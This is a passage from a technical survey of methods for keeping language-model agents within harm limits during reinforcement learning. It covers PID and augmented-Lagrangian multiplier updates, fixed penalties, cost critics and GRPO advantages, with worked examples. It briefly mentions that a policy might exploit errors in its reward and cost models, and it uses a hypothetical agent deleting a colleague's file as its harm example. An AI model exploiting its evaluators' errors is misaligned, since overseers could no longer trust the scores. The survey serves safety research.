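The case for a proportional term is stronger when cost readings come from old episodes. With readings three updates old and no friction, dual ascent makes the swings grow more than fivefold over 120 updates. With K_P = 1 and the same delay, the swings still halve in about 15 updates.

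Momentum is a standard way to speed up ordinary training, but it has the opposite effect on a multiplier. Sohrabi and colleagues proved that the usual positive momentum corresponds to a negative K_P, which acts as negative friction. They separately tuned dual ascent, positive and negative momentum, Adam and their own method on a small classification problem with a known solution, and only their method reached the correct multipliers.

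They also trained image classifiers in which at most 30% of each layer's units could stay active. With dual ascent, layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, which wasted capacity. With K_P = 8, all layers ended within 2 points of the limit, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. Raising K_P further eventually left the models slightly over the limit. They advise starting with a large K_P and then trying values of K_I around a step size that works for dual ascent. This advice is sound for constraints like this one, which the trainer can compute without sampling, but noise in the costs limits how large K_P can be.

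### Windup

Windup occurs when the running sum of errors grows so large, in either direction, that the controller keeps correcting long after the error has gone.

If the sum could go negative, an agent that did no harm for 50 updates under a 5% limit would bring it down to −2.5. Harm could then stay 5 percentage points over the limit for 50 updates before the sum became positive again. Step 3 of the algorithm prevents this by keeping the sum at or above zero. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) keeps the same floor, along with a smoothed proportional term and a derivative measured over a longer window.

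Nothing in the algorithm stops the sum from growing too large. An agent that starts far above its limit adds to the sum at every update, even while it is improving as fast as it can. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, met this problem with robots under tight limits. They tried PID control first, but the oscillation persisted. They then replaced the sum with a weighted average:

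I ← I + w(g − I)

where w is between 0 and 1. This sum can never exceed the largest recent excess, so it doesn't wind up. But it also falls to zero when the excess does, so it cannot hold λ at a positive price. In the spending model with K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.1, the agent would settle 45 cents over its limit.

The paper's algorithm box gives a different version, which adds w·(g − I) only when that is positive. The sum can then never fall, so every unusually bad batch can raise it permanently. Hengrui Zhang and colleagues report fewer violations than several earlier methods on two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25. Their method also changed how the robot explored and how it learned to predict cost, so the results are weak support for either version of the sum.

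Another fix for windup is the dual restart, which sets λ to zero as soon as the constraint holds. Sohrabi and colleagues found in an image-classifier test that restarts prevented overshoot completely but left some layers up to 1.2 percentage points over the limit. They also point out that a noisy estimate can wrongly indicate that the constraint holds. If an office agent's true rate of harmful episodes is exactly at its 5% limit, 60% of batches of 64 independent episodes contain three or fewer harmful ones, and each such batch would reset λ to zero.

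### Disturbance rejection

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) treats everything the controller cannot model as a single disturbance, estimates it from recent measurements and counteracts it. Mingxu Zhang and colleagues applied it to the multiplier in 2026 with two additions to PID control. The first is a target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the final limit. The second is an observer, a small running calculation that estimates the disturbance from the cost's rate of change.

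Their rule is equivalent to PID control applied to the gap between the cost and the moving target, plus a term for the target's curvature. With a constant target, it reduces to ordinary PID control with particular gains. The observer is therefore a way of choosing gains, and only the moving target changes the form of the rule.

The falling target reduces windup. Suppose the office agent starts with harm in 30% of episodes and improves steadily to 5% over 40 updates. The excesses over a fixed 5% limit add up to about 5, which adds 0.5 to λ at K_I = 0.1. If the target falls at the same pace as the harm, the excesses add up to almost nothing. However, λ does not enforce the real limit until the target reaches it.

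On a simulated racing-car task trained with PPO, cost exceeded its limit in 81% of training under dual ascent, 72% under PID control and 47% under ADRC. The standard deviations were 19 to 25 percentage points, so the difference between the first two figures may be due to chance. With TRPO instead of PPO, the figures were 64%, 49% and 34%. In a separate PPO comparison, Mingxu Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time. The violation rate was 33% for the full method, 54% without the observer, 65% without the moving target and 79% for PID control.

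With PPO, violation rates still ranged from 33% to 63% across five settings of the target's speed, though all were lower than PID control's in the same comparison. With few episodes, the automatic choice of observer gain would probably cause more trouble than the speed setting. It uses the largest ratio seen so far between changes in the cost's acceleration and changes in the cost or its speed. This ratio can become very large when two noisy readings are almost equal, and a larger observer gain strengthens the derivative part of the rule. A developer could use the moving target with fixed gains and no observer.

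### Controllers in language-model training

Language-model trainers already use PID controllers, but mostly for quantities that are much easier to measure than harm. In *Pixelis* (2026), Zhou trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that examines images and videos with tools such as zooming and text recognition. A PID controller adjusted the weight of the KL penalty to keep the average KL near 0.15 per token. In a later stage, when the agent learned at test time, the average stayed below 0.2. When Zhou removed the safeguards against drift, the average rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. This comparison supports limiting drift, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the PID controller.

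In *EntroPIC* (2025), Yang, Xu and colleagues at Tencent used proportional and integral terms, with no derivative, to control entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. Their rule gives more weight to successful answers when entropy is too high, which lowers it, and more weight to failed answers when entropy is too low. They proved that a proportional term alone reaches the target if every answer comes from the current policy. With answers from an older policy, as in asynchronous agent training, it leaves a permanent error that only the integral term removes. The method worked in training on more than a million prompts.

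*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) adjusts its KL penalty with a "log-space proportional controller", which Daniel Ziegler and colleagues introduced in 2019. The controller multiplies the previous weight by a factor that depends on the current error, so it accumulates errors much as dual ascent does. Despite its name, it has no separate proportional term to damp the cycle.

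KL and entropy are averaged over every token the model writes, so a single batch can provide hundreds of thousands of measurements, while a yes-or-no cost provides only one per episode. The success of these controllers therefore shows that the rules work inside a language-model trainer, but not that they work with a signal as noisy as a harm rate.

The closest example with an agent is the budget training by Lamb and colleagues, which uses plain dual ascent with a separate multiplier for each budget. They leave the overspend rate unsmoothed so that it reflects only the current policy. Adding PID control would mean choosing two more gains for each multiplier, or assuming that one set of gains suits every budget. *CSPO* (2026) describes the extra settings as a drawback of PID control even with one constraint. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) notes that with several constraints, the cost gradients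 can also reinforce each other and destabilise the multipliers.

### Choosing the terms

The integral term is always necessary, because only the sum of past errors can keep λ positive once the agent's cost is at its limit. Whether to add a proportional term depends on the noise, the length of the run and how strongly the policy responds to λ.

In a loop without friction, a swing halves in about 1.4/(bK_P) updates. For this to take at most 25 updates in a run of 120, K_P has to be at least 0.56 in the spending model. To keep the noise in λ below a fifth of its correct value λ*, K_P can be at most 0.2λ*/σ, which is 1.25 for σ = 0.08. Any K_P between these limits is reasonable, with ν around 0.5 if λ is still too jumpy. The thresholds of 25 updates and a fifth are judgement calls, and the developer has to estimate b and λ* from a trial run.

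Sometimes no value of K_P satisfies both conditions. If the policy responded to λ only a fifth as strongly, with b = 0.02, K_P would have to be at least 2.8, far above the ceiling. The developer should then either keep K_P below the ceiling and accept slower damping, or reduce σ by spreading the episodes over more tasks. If a trial run with dual ascent settles without large swings, the developer can leave out the proportional term, which would mostly add jitter.

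The derivative term is hard to justify in a run of about a hundred updates with noisy costs. In the spending model, the true rise is 5 cents per update, while the noise in the difference between two batches is about 11 cents. Measuring the rise over 15 updates, as Stooke and colleagues did, makes it stand out clearly, but under dual ascent spending peaks at update 16, so the term would respond too late to prevent the overspending. The term is more useful in runs of thousands of updates, or for costs such as token counts when the average varies little from batch to batch.

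## Augmented Lagrangian, optimistic and fixed-penalty updates

The proportional term of a PID controller adds the present excess to the price. The augmented Lagrangian, which Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell separately proposed in 1969, gets nearly the same price from a squared penalty in the training objective. If the cost had to equal its limit exactly, the objective would be

J_R − λg − (c/2)g²

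where c is a positive penalty coefficient. This form would also penalise the agent for doing less harm than the limit allows. To avoid that, the derivation adds a variable u ≥ 0 for the unused part of the limit, requires g + u = 0, and replaces g with g + u in the objective. The best choice of u makes g + u equal to max(g, −λ/c), which gives

J_R − (1/2c)·[max(0, λ + cg)² − λ²]

The slope of this objective with respect to the policy's weights is ∇J_R − max(0, λ + cg)∇g. Each policy step therefore trains on reward minus cost at an effective price of

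max(0, λ + cg)

With λ = 0.8 and c = 1, the office agent's effective multiplier is 0.844 after a batch with 6 harmful episodes out of 64, and 0.781 after a batch with 2.

The squared term also makes the required 40% of fast work the highest-scoring mix for the careful-or-fast agent, which a constant multiplier of 0.8 did not do alone. The correct multiplier is still 0.8.

The classical augmented Lagrangian method trains the policy to its best response in each round and then sets λ to max(0, λ + cg). With c = 10 and λ starting at 0, the careful-or-fast agent always works fast in the first round, which raises λ to 0.75. In the second round the agent exceeds the limit by only half a percentage point, and λ reaches 0.8. Language-model trainers instead take one or a few policy steps per round and use a smaller dual step η.

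### Friction and curvature

In the spending model, the effective price λ + cg changes the update to g′ = g + a − b(λ + cg). The squared penalty therefore removes a fraction bc of the excess g at every update, as a proportional gain of K_P = c does.

The general case has one more term. Stooke and colleagues give the friction matrix under a squared penalty as

A + c∇g∇gᵀ + cg∇²g

The middle term is the same friction that a proportional term adds. The last term depends on the curvature of the cost and can add or remove friction. It removes friction when the agent is over its limit and the cost curves downward, or under its limit and the cost curves upward.

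Suppose a single weight x sets the office agent's harm rate through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the limit is 5%. Together, the two added terms add friction when the harm rate is between about 2.5% and 67.5%. Outside that range their sum is negative and the penalty makes swings worse, as it would for an agent that starts with harm in 80% of its episodes. Stooke and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a proportional term, whose friction matrix has no such extra part.

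### Optimistic ascent and the equivalence

Optimistic dual ascent extrapolates from the last change in the excess:

λ ← max(0, λ + ηg + ω(g − previous g))

Apart from the treatment of the floor, this is PI control (PID without the derivative term), with K_I = η and K_P = ω.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that this rule and the augmented Lagrangian can produce exactly the same sequence of policies. Ignore the floor and write P for the augmented Lagrangian's effective price, λ + cg. After a policy step changes the excess from g to g′, dual ascent adds ηg′ to λ, and the penalty part changes by c(g′ − g). Therefore

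P′ = P + ηg′ + c(g′ − g)

which is the optimistic rule with ω = c. The two methods store different multipliers but multiply the cost gradient by the same number.

The exact match requires an equality constraint, a constant c equal to ω, matching starting values and one policy step per multiplier update. The policy's optimiser can be any method that uses only gradients, including Adam. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien confirmed the match numerically on a one-variable problem, minimising x²/2 subject to eˣ = e.

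The match also means that a developer can't avoid the unhelpful curvature by choosing PI control. In Stooke and colleagues' matrix for PI control, the λ inside A is the full price, including the proportional part. In their matrix for the squared penalty, the λ inside A is only the stored multiplier, so the rest of the price appears as the separate term cg∇²g. The two matrices are identical when written in terms of the same price.

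For an "at most d" constraint, the two methods apply the multiplier's zero floor at different points and can follow different paths. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that they still settle at the same solutions under strict complementary slackness. This condition requires the multiplier to be positive when the cost is exactly at its limit and zero when the cost is below it, so it excludes an agent that reaches its limit exactly without any penalty.

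Their result guarantees for the first time that optimistic ascent converges to any strict local solution that meets some standard regularity conditions, provided it starts nearby and has exact costs, a large enough ω and small enough steps. Plain dual ascent can fail at such a solution if the Lagrangian curves the wrong way in directions that change the cost. The required ω depends on the solution, so the developer doesn't know it in advance. A very large ω makes the problem ill-conditioned, which can slow convergence. In the spending model with η = 0.1, c can be almost 20 before the loop becomes unstable, but only about 4 if cost readings are three updates old.

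The augmented Lagrangian and PI control are no longer equivalent when the trainer takes several policy steps per multiplier update, as PPO usually does on each batch. The augmented Lagrangian should recompute its effective multiplier as the excess changes, while PI control keeps it fixed until the next update. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in this case. For an agent, however, recomputing the effective multiplier would require the excess of a partly updated policy, for which the trainer has no episodes, so the trainer would probably keep it fixed under either method.

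### What noise does to a squared penalty

If the measured excess is off by an error with standard deviation σ and mean zero, the average of its square is

g² + σ²

The extra σ² matters only because it varies with the harm rate. When that rate is below 50%, σ² falls as harm falls, so a penalty on the squared measurement rewards the agent for reducing harm even when harm is already at the limit.

The floor adds a second bias. Suppose λ = 0, the agent is exactly at its limit, c = 10 and the error is normally distributed with σ = 0.08. Half of the batches have a negative excess and give a price of zero. The rest give a positive price, and the overall average is

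cσ/√(2π) = 10 × 0.08 × 0.399 ≈ 0.32

The agent needs no penalty, but it trains under one that averages 40% of the correct multiplier in the careful-or-fast example. With c = 1, the average penalty is only 0.03. The stored λ is already zero, so it cannot fall to compensate.

Under the same conditions, the optimistic rule's multiplier averages about 2.0 after 100 updates with ω = 10 and η = 0.1, if the policy does not respond. The multiplier drifts upward because the floor cuts off part of a large fall, while the next rise counts in full. A developer can avoid this upward drift by storing only the running sum and recomputing the proportional part at each update, as in Stooke and colleagues' algorithm.

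Using the same batch to compute both the price and the cost gradient it multiplies adds another bias. For example, suppose the office agent, which does harm only on the risky 18% of its tasks, has a limit equal to its true rate of 10%. A batch of eight tasks with three risky ones has a high measured cost, and therefore a high price and a strong cost gradient. A batch without risky tasks has a low price but no cost gradient, so the low price has no effect. The average price, weighted by the gradients, is therefore about 0.055c above λ (0.55 with c = 10 and 0.055 with c = 1), even if the price never reaches its floor.

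The trainer can remove this last bias by splitting the tasks into two halves and using each half's cost to set the effective multiplier for the other half's gradient. But each half's cost estimate has a larger error, about 0.113 instead of 0.08, which raises the floor's bias at c = 10 from 0.32 to 0.45. Using the previous batch's cost avoids the split but adds a delay of one update. With so few episodes, keeping c near 1 is simpler, since all the biases in the augmented Lagrangian's effective multiplier are small there.

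Noise also interferes with the usual schedules for c. In one experiment, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien doubled ω whenever the violation was above 0.01 and had not shrunk by at least 1% since the previous step. This reduced the overshoot when costs were exact. But if σ = 0.08 and the agent is exactly at its limit, chance alone would trigger a doubling at about half of all updates, so ω would grow roughly 32-fold in ten updates.

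### One multiplier per state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits the expected future cost from each state separately, which requires a separate multiplier for each state. A neural network computes these multipliers from the state.

The network makes overshoot worse because its states share weights. When gradient ascent raises the price at a hazardous state x, the price at another state y changes roughly in proportion to

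F(x) · ∇λ(x)·∇λ(y)

where F(x) is the violation at x and the gradients are with respect to the network's weights. Similar states tend to have similar gradients, so an overshoot at one hazard also raises the price at safe places nearby. As the policy changes, it visits different states, and later updates can erase a price that an unvisited hazard still needs. In an office agent, too high a price on deleting shared folders could spread to deleting temporary files.

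Jiaming Zhang and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, whose penalty responds to a violation before the multiplier network has adjusted. They also train the network by regression towards the target max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)), where ρ is the penalty coefficient. Where the target is above zero, the first plain gradient step of this regression points in the same direction as gradient ascent. Any advantage over gradient ascent must come from later steps towards the same target, which can correct the multipliers at neighbouring states.

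The penalty coefficient ρ grows by 1%, up to a maximum of 5, whenever the root-mean-square violation exceeds 1/ρ. This rule is much less sensitive to noise than one that doubles ρ, but it is slow. If an agent's trainer applied it once per update, ρ could grow at most 3.3-fold in 120 updates.

Tests of the method used eight simulated-robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds each and 4 million steps per run. The robots had to reach goals, press buttons, circle within boundaries or move fast without breaking a speed limit. The policy took 200 steps between multiplier updates, and the tolerance for expected future cost was 0.1. The method had the best combination of return and cost among eight algorithms, averaged over all tasks and the last tenth of training. A single multiplier and an earlier multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control and another augmented Lagrangian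 method reduced the oscillation but often lowered return. Replacing the regression with gradient ascent brought back some of the oscillation.

The paper plots these returns and costs but gives no table of values, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Its convergence proof assumes that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy, that the policy reaches its best response in each round, and that the network fits its targets exactly. The robots could reuse up to 2 million stored steps, whereas an agent that produces about three harmful episodes per update would give such a network very little to learn from.

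### Optimistic updates for language models

Li and colleagues, whose two-player example spiralled outward under plain gradient steps, use optimistic updates for both the policy and the multiplier. In each round, the trainer first predicts the next policy and multiplier from the previous round's predictions. It then returns to the round's starting point and takes the actual steps, updating the policy with the predicted multiplier and the multiplier with the predicted policy's cost.

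Their theorem covers the last policy, not just an average over training. With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the optimal and current policies plus the squared error of the multipliers is at most a constant times r^(t−1) after t rounds, for some r below 1. The theorem assumes that:

- some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare;
- all reward and cost scores are bounded;
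- the reference model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability;
- training can choose each answer's probability freely and compute all averages exactly.

For a policy network, Li and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. Their long-run bound on the remaining error is 2/(1 − r) times a quantity that depends on the error of each policy update. If r = 0.99, this factor is 200. The extension allows for sampling errors in the policy updates, but the multiplier's updates use exact average costs, so it doesn't cover the noise that matters most for agents.

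In a small test with two possible answers, the optimal policy gave the more rewarding answer 30% of the time. The optimistic method converged to this policy, while the standard method kept oscillating.

The language-model experiment used a simpler algorithm, which updated the policy with ordinary PPO and applied optimism only to ln λ, replacing the current excess g with 2g − previous g. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 prompts with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They chose large step sizes to destabilise the standard method. The optimistic version satisfied the constraint with competitive reward, while the standard version ended with worse safety scores. The same reward and cost models also scored the final answers, so the evaluation could not detect whether the policy had exploited their errors.

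Since 2g − previous g equals g + (g − previous g), this is PI control of ln λ with equal gains. Equal gains provide little damping when the dual step is small. In the spending model with K_P = K_I = 0.1, a swing takes about 138 updates to halve, compared with 13 when K_P = 1. The experiment suggests that some extrapolation helps with large steps, but it doesn't test different values of ω or include a standard method with well-chosen steps for comparison. For an agent run of a hundred updates, a larger, separately chosen ω is probably better.

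### A fixed penalty that switches off

Pandit and colleagues avoid the feedback loop by not updating the multiplier at all. Their objective is

J_R − λ·max(0, J_C − d)

with a constant λ. Unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, this rectified one stops at the limit. In the careful-or-fast example, an ordinary weight of 0.85 made the agent always work carefully. With the rectified penalty and exact costs, any weight above 0.8 makes the 40% mix the best policy, so the developer needs only a number larger than λ*.

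According to their theorem, if rewards are at most R_max in size and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. In the proof, a policy with a larger violation would score below R_max − λε, which is at most zero. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty and would score at least zero, so the first policy could not be the best. But the policy within the limit is certain to score at least zero only if rewards are never negative. If they can be negative, λ has to be twice as large.

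For an office agent with rewards of 0 or 1 and a permitted violation of one percentage point, the theorem gives a sufficient weight of 100. The developer can often find a smaller weight that is also sufficient. If some policy does no harm and finishes 60% of tasks, then λ* is at most (1 − 0.6)/0.05 = 8, because loosening the limit cannot raise success above 100%.

An unnecessarily large weight does not change the theoretical optimum, but it can disrupt training. The trainer applies the cost gradient at full weight when the batch's average cost exceeds the limit, and not at all otherwise. In the spending model with exact costs, a weight of 1 keeps spending within 5 cents of the limit, better than any controller in the earlier examples. A weight of 20 would push spending from just above the limit to zero in one update, and spending would take about 20 updates to recover. In a real run, PPO's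 clipping would limit such jumps.

With noisy costs, the harm rate again depends on the fixed weight. At a 5% limit, the penalty switches on when at least 4 of 64 episodes are harmful. This happens by chance even when the true rate is well below 5%, and the batches that trigger it also have the strongest cost gradients. The table shows where the careful-or-fast agent would settle on average if episodes were independent. With exact costs, every row would show 5% harm and 64% success.

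| Fixed weight | Harm rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 62.9% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 61.8% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 61.0% |

Choosing a large weight to make sure it exceeds λ* would therefore give up most of the success that the limit permits. To get 5% harm, the developer would have to tune the weight through trial runs, which a learned multiplier was meant to avoid.

Pandit and colleagues' results depended on the weight in a similar way. Their main run used a weight of 20. With weights between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts stayed on the unsafe side of the boundary. With a weight of 30, all answers were on the safe side, but many became much less helpful. The researchers acknowledge that the right weight depends on the task.

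The human evaluation of the two cost models on JailbreakBench was part of an ablation that also varied the policy objective:

| Cost model | Policy objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

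The fixed penalty improved safety with both cost models, by about twice as much with the new one as with the old. The classifier WildGuard ranked the four combinations in the same order. On the team's own prompts, the fixed penalty and the new cost model together raised the share of safe answers from 64.0% to 93.6%.

The gain may come more from the heavy weight than from the rectified form. The ablation includes neither an ordinary fixed penalty of 20 nor a learned multiplier with a stricter limit. It is also unclear whether the penalty ever switched off. The listed limit is −0.4 or −0.5, but the new cost model's scores lie between 0 and 1, so every batch would exceed it. The minus sign may just be notation, since the paper elsewhere treats 0.5 as the boundary of safety. But an average limit of 0.5 could allow nearly half of all answers to be harmful, so it would not by itself explain the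 much lower rates of harmful answers in the ablation.

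## Cost value heads and group comparisons

All of these update rules use each batch of episodes to estimate the average cost, which updates λ, and the cost gradient, which λ multiplies in the policy step. The average cost requires only a total for each episode, while the gradient depends on how the trainer credits cost to individual actions. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) updates the multipliers using the measured violation and describes the policy's gradient as the more convoluted calculation. A critic that predicts future cost can help estimate the gradient, but its predictions are a poor basis for updating λ.

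### Why λ should not follow a critic

Suppose a critic underestimates the office agent's future cost by 3 percentage points at every point in an episode. This hardly affects the policy step, because the error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another. But if the same predictions are used to update λ, dual ascent holds predicted harm at 5% while true harm is 8%. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that when cost is near the limit, a small error can move λ in the wrong direction.

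In methods that reuse old experience, the critic also tends to underestimate cost. These methods train the policy to choose actions with low predicted cost, and some predictions are low only by mistake. For example, suppose the office agent can share a file in four ways, each harmful 5% of the time, and the critic's prediction for each is typically off by 2 percentage points. The lowest of the four predictions averages 2.9%. If the limit is 5%, a multiplier updated using that prediction falls even though the true rate of harm is exactly at the limit. The bias can then accumulate, because the critic's low predictions become training targets for earlier steps.

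Wu and colleagues found severe underestimation, along with frequent violations, when they compared a standard method's predictions on simulated robots with the average cost of 100 test episodes. Their remedy is to train several critics and use

mean prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

for both the policy step and λ. They used four or six critics and, on nearly all tasks, k = 0.5. If six critics had independent errors, this would almost exactly cancel the underestimation in the file-sharing example. Real critics trained on the same data share many errors, so the correction is weaker.

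The full method, which also uses an augmented Lagrangian, outperformed PID control with an ordinary critic when data were limited. Setting k = 0 increased violations, and on two tasks the policy never settled within its limit. But on one task with sparse costs, the conservative estimate did not overestimate cost early in training. An agent's harm is also sparse, and critics trained on very few harmful episodes may all predict almost no harm, leaving little disagreement to add to the cost estimate.

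*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still attributes constraint violations in off-policy methods to underestimated costs. A trainer that collects new episodes for each update can avoid this problem by using their total costs. The argument for also using older data is that the new totals are few and noisy. For this reason, Liang, Que and Modiano (2018) used old data in the multiplier update in *Accelerated Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and reported faster learning on a simulated robot.

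A critic can also reduce the noise without adding its bias. The trainer would have it predict the cost of every training task from the task description, and then use

Ĵ_C = average prediction over all tasks + average of (actual cost − prediction) over the batch

The critic's bias cancels if the batch's tasks are a random sample and the critic has not yet trained on these episodes. With eight attempts at each of eight tasks and the risky tasks from the earlier example, a perfect critic would reduce the error of one reading from 0.080 to 0.026. A poor critic would reduce the error less, or even add noise, but would not shift the average.

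### What a cost value head predicts

A cost value head is a small output layer on top of a language model. At a point s_t in an episode, it outputs V_C(s_t), the predicted cost from there to the end. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and a target. The simplest target is the cost that the agent actually went on to incur. A bootstrapped target uses the next prediction instead:

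c_t + V_C(s_{t+1})

where c_t is the cost of the current step. Bootstrapping makes the target less noisy, because it doesn't depend on everything that happens later, but it passes on the head's own errors.

The cost advantage of an action is how much worse things look after it than before. Its one-step version is

δ_t = c_t + V_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t)

Most trainers compute the cost advantage as a weighted sum, A_C = δ_t + mδ_{t+1} + m²δ_{t+2} + …, where m is between 0 and 1. When m = 0, the advantage relies on the next prediction. When m = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the actual remaining cost minus V_C(s_t).

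The table shows an episode in which an office agent deletes a colleague's file while tidying a shared folder. The agent receives a cost of 1 when it deletes the file, and the predicted further cost is then zero because the episode already counts as harmful.

| Turn | Predicted cost before the turn | A_C with m = 0 | A_C with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the shared folder | 0.10 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
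| Checks who owns the files | 0.30 | −0.20 | +0.70 |
| Deletes a colleague's file anyway | 0.10 | +0.90 | +0.90 |

The policy step uses A_R − λA_C, where A_R is the reward advantage. If λ = 0.8 and the ownership check has no effect on task success, the check receives +0.16 with m = 0 and −0.56 with m = 1. The check was a sensible action in an episode that ended badly, and only m = 0 rewards it. It does so only because the cost value head correctly predicted that the check would lower the risk.

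If a single head predicts reward minus λ times cost, its correct output changes whenever λ does. In the PID example, λ fell from 0.895 to 0.784 in one update. Where the predicted cost is 0.3, the combined prediction should immediately rise by 0.033, but a single head needs more training to make that change. Until then, part of the advantage reflects an old λ, which adds delay to a loop already prone to oscillate. With separate heads, neither prediction depends on λ, so the trainer can apply the new λ at once. Under dual ascent with a small step, λ changes slowly enough that a single head could mostly keep up.

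Girgis and colleagues compared PPO with their group-based method in a driving experiment, using a critic with one head for the reward and one for each constraint. The critic was a second copy of the 3-billion-parameter policy model. They trained it for 200 steps before the first policy update, which is more than the total number of steps in many agent runs.

### Memory, rare harm and long contexts

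According to *RC-GRPO* (2026), PPO's separate value network doubles the memory footprint, and GRPO saves about half by leaving it out. Adding value heads to the policy model would need almost no extra memory, but training them would also change weights that the policy uses.

Rare harm makes the cost value head harder to train. A run of 120 updates with 64 episodes each contains about 384 harmful episodes at a 5% rate. The head must learn from these which of thousands of actions raised the risk. A head that always outputs 0.05 has a mean squared error of 0.0475, so a low error does not show that the head has learned anything. A developer should compare the head's error with that of the constant prediction on held-out episodes.

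In long contexts, discounting can also shrink a distant cost to almost nothing in the cost value head's training target. Girgis and colleagues computed advantages for each token, with m = 0.95 and a discount of 0.99 per token. At that discount, harm 1,000 tokens ahead counts for only 0.00004 of its full value. The two settings together also halve the weight on later prediction errors every 11 tokens. They may suit a short driving plan, but an office agent's episode can run to tens of thousands of tokens. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats each whole turn as one step, which reduces thousands of steps to dozens. A developer could then drop the discount, so that late harm counts as much as early harm.

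Turn-PPO worked better than earlier PPO and GRPO methods on multi-turn agents, but its results were very sensitive to the learning rate, and the critic needed a higher rate than the policy. PPO also benefited from varied tasks within a batch, while GRPO benefited from more attempts at each task. With a critic, the trainer can run 64 episodes on 64 different tasks, which makes the cost estimate used to update λ as accurate as one from 64 separate evaluation episodes. A cost value head can therefore stabilize λ even though the λ update doesn't use its predictions.

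*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found neither PPO nor GRPO uniformly better. PPO generally performed better with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed PPO that relied heavily on bootstrapping, and it matched PPO that bootstrapped only lightly. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. Training a critic was worth the extra compute at small compute budgets, whereas at large budgets GRPO matched PPO with less compute. The experiments used one starting model in each language-model setting and did not vary the size of the critic.

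These results favour a critic for a developer who can run only 64 long episodes per update. But they concern reward, and agents usually succeed far more often than they do harm. A reward head may have thousands of successes to learn from when a cost head has a few hundred violations. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that even reward critics are hard to judge. Its turn-based method and PPO both trained their critics on final outcomes without bootstrapping, yet the turn-based method's critic explained more of the variation late in training. The paper cautions that each critic was tested on its own policy's episodes, so the turn-based method's episodes may simply have been easier to predict. Each method also had only one run per model size.

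Some methods give step-level credit without a trained critic. *ProAct* (2026) warns that giving every step the same advantage can easily lead to model collapse, and instead adds a Monte Carlo critic, which estimates a state's value by sampling. *TRCA* (2026) describes GiGPO, which compares actions from different episodes that pass through the same state, and GraphGPO, which joins episodes into a graph of states. If three of eight attempts open the same folder, a trainer could compare the harm that followed each attempt's next action. This comparison would work best where states recur exactly, which is less likely once an agent has written several paragraphs of its own.

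### Comparing episodes in a group

Ordinary GRPO compares whole episodes. If a share q of the attempts at one task are harmful, the cost advantage is 1 − q for a harmful attempt and −q for a harmless one. When q is 0 or 1, every cost advantage is zero, so increasing λ has no effect. Lamb and colleagues derive this cancellation for overspending agents.

The cancellation does not bias the gradient's direction, because subtracting the group's own mean only multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 1/8 for groups of eight, as the same derivation shows. Learning is difficult on a task where the agent almost always does harm, because its attempts contain almost no evidence about what would work better.

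The multiplier can make this worse. Suppose the office agent always does harm on 6% of its tasks and does harm in 4% of attempts at the others. Its overall rate is 9.8%, so λ rises. The extra pressure acts only on the other tasks, and even if harm there falls to zero, the overall rate is still 6%. λ then keeps rising, and the agent succeeds less and less often on tasks where it is already harmless. In practice, caution learned on some tasks may spread to the tasks where the agent always did harm and reduce harm there too.

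A cost value head wouldn't reliably solve this. Once it correctly predicts a cost of 1 from the start of a task that always ends in harm, the cost advantage is zero there too. A graded cost does help, because the trainer can prefer an attempt that deletes two files to one that deletes forty, even when all eight attempts do harm. Lamb and colleagues added a penalty for how far the cost exceeds its limit partly for this reason.

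Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, √(q(1 − q)), which changes the advantages as follows:

| Harmful attempts out of 8 | Harmful attempt, divided | Harmless attempt, divided | Harmful attempt, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a violating attempt a score of 2.65 if it is the only violation among eight attempts, compared with 1 if four of the eight violate. The higher score is reasonable for a real violation, but a cost model with a 3% false-alarm rate will flag exactly one attempt in about a fifth of harmless groups. At λ = 0.8, the division raises that attempt's penalty from 0.70 to 2.12, so training strongly discourages whatever the agent did in it.

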